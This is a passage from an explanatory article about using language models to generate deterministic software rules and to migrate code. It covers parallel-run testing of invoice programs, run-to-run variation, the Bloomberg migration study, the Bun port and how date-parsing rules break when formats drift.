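The accounts department could do the same with a new invoice program. For a month, it would pay from the old program's output and list every invoice on which the two programs disagreed. If they agreed on all of 3,000 invoices, the rate of disagreement would be below 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence, by the rule of three. This limit applies only to invoices like the ones in the trial. A trial in May would not include the credit notes that suppliers send at the end of the year.

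The comparison works best when both programs are deterministic, because every difference then has a cause that a developer can find. If the old system were a language model, some differences would come from its own variation between runs. Agreement does not show that either program is right, since a faithful port copies the old program's mistakes. Sometimes the two should differ. Prisma, a database company, describes a script that made the old version of Bun use more and more memory, passing 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version levelled off at about 118 megabytes.

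### Does it matter that the writing varies?

The engineer Steven Sklar used to object to AI-written software because the same prompt can produce different code. In *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (2026), he argues that the result has to be exact but there are many correct ways to reach it, and that human developers have always solved the same problem in different languages with different code. He recommends having models build tested tools that do the same thing on every run.

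This is a good argument when the checks cover everything that matters. Where they do not, two programs can pass the same tests and still behave differently. Suppose the accounts department had kept separate rules for each supplier. The model's first rule, which took the first written-out date on the page, would then have passed, because nobody would have run it on invoice 20417. It would have worked until the supplier added a line:

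```
Ordered 28 March 2026
Issued 3 April 2026
Pay by 3 May 2026
```

The first rule returns 28 March and the stricter one returns 3 April. Each rule is deterministic, but the model's output that day would have determined which one the department deployed. The department should therefore store the approved rules as well as the prompt that produced them. If it had the model rewrite the rules every month, it would create its own version drift.

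Using the model to write the rules also shifts work from writing to checking, which can take more effort. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes using models to propose 2,333 updates to the company's software. For C++ programs, the system could build the new version and run its tests before anyone looked at it, and the teams that owned the programs accepted 34.2 percent of the updates. For Python programs, a wrong choice of library could pass every automatic check and fail only once the program was in use. Teams accepted 10.5 percent of those updates and never made a decision on most of the rest. The programs differed in other ways too, so easier checking may not explain the whole gap.

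Corchero and colleagues also found that variation did matter when they used a model to sort programs into categories, each with its own update method. The model could put the same program in different categories on different runs, which made failures harder to trace, so they replaced it with a lookup table. They let the model do more of the writing as models improved, but never let it judge whether an update was correct.

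Old software often contains rules that nobody documented. Bun's Zig code ignored a leftover byte at the end of certain texts, and the Rust version crashed on it until the team restored the old behaviour. A model that translates code at least has the old rule in its input, whereas a model that writes new rules from examples will miss a special case unless one of the examples includes it. Some information is not in the code. At Bloomberg, the source code did not show which scripts were still in use or which library versions ran on which machines, so the engineers took this from records of the running systems.

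Some tasks need more than a short list of rules. Trooskens and colleagues also tested 5,680 invoices from hundreds of suppliers, many of them badly scanned. Regexes alone got 20.3 percent of the key fields right, and only about 10 percent of customer names. A model run directly on the invoices got 80 percent of the key fields right. The researchers matched that figure with fixed code that called a model for each extraction. The order of the steps in that design is deterministic, but the extracted values can again vary between runs.

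Frozen rules can also go out of date. If the new supplier replaces "Issued" with "Date of issue", the rule finds nothing and the invoice goes to the model or a clerk. A change that still fits the pattern is harder to notice. Suppose the supplier of invoice 20417 moves its billing to an American office, which writes the month first. The regex still matches, and the day-first rule turns 4 March into 3 April.

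The software can catch many of these errors by rejecting impossible dates, since 03/15/2026 has no day-first reading. About 60 percent of days fall after the 12th of the month, so if invoice dates are spread evenly, the chance that five invoices in a row escape this check is only about 1 percent. But a supplier that always bills on the first of the month would never trigger the check. Its invoice of 1 April, written 04/01/2026, would enter the accounts as 4 January, and the department would notice only if it also compared each invoice date with the day the invoice arrived.
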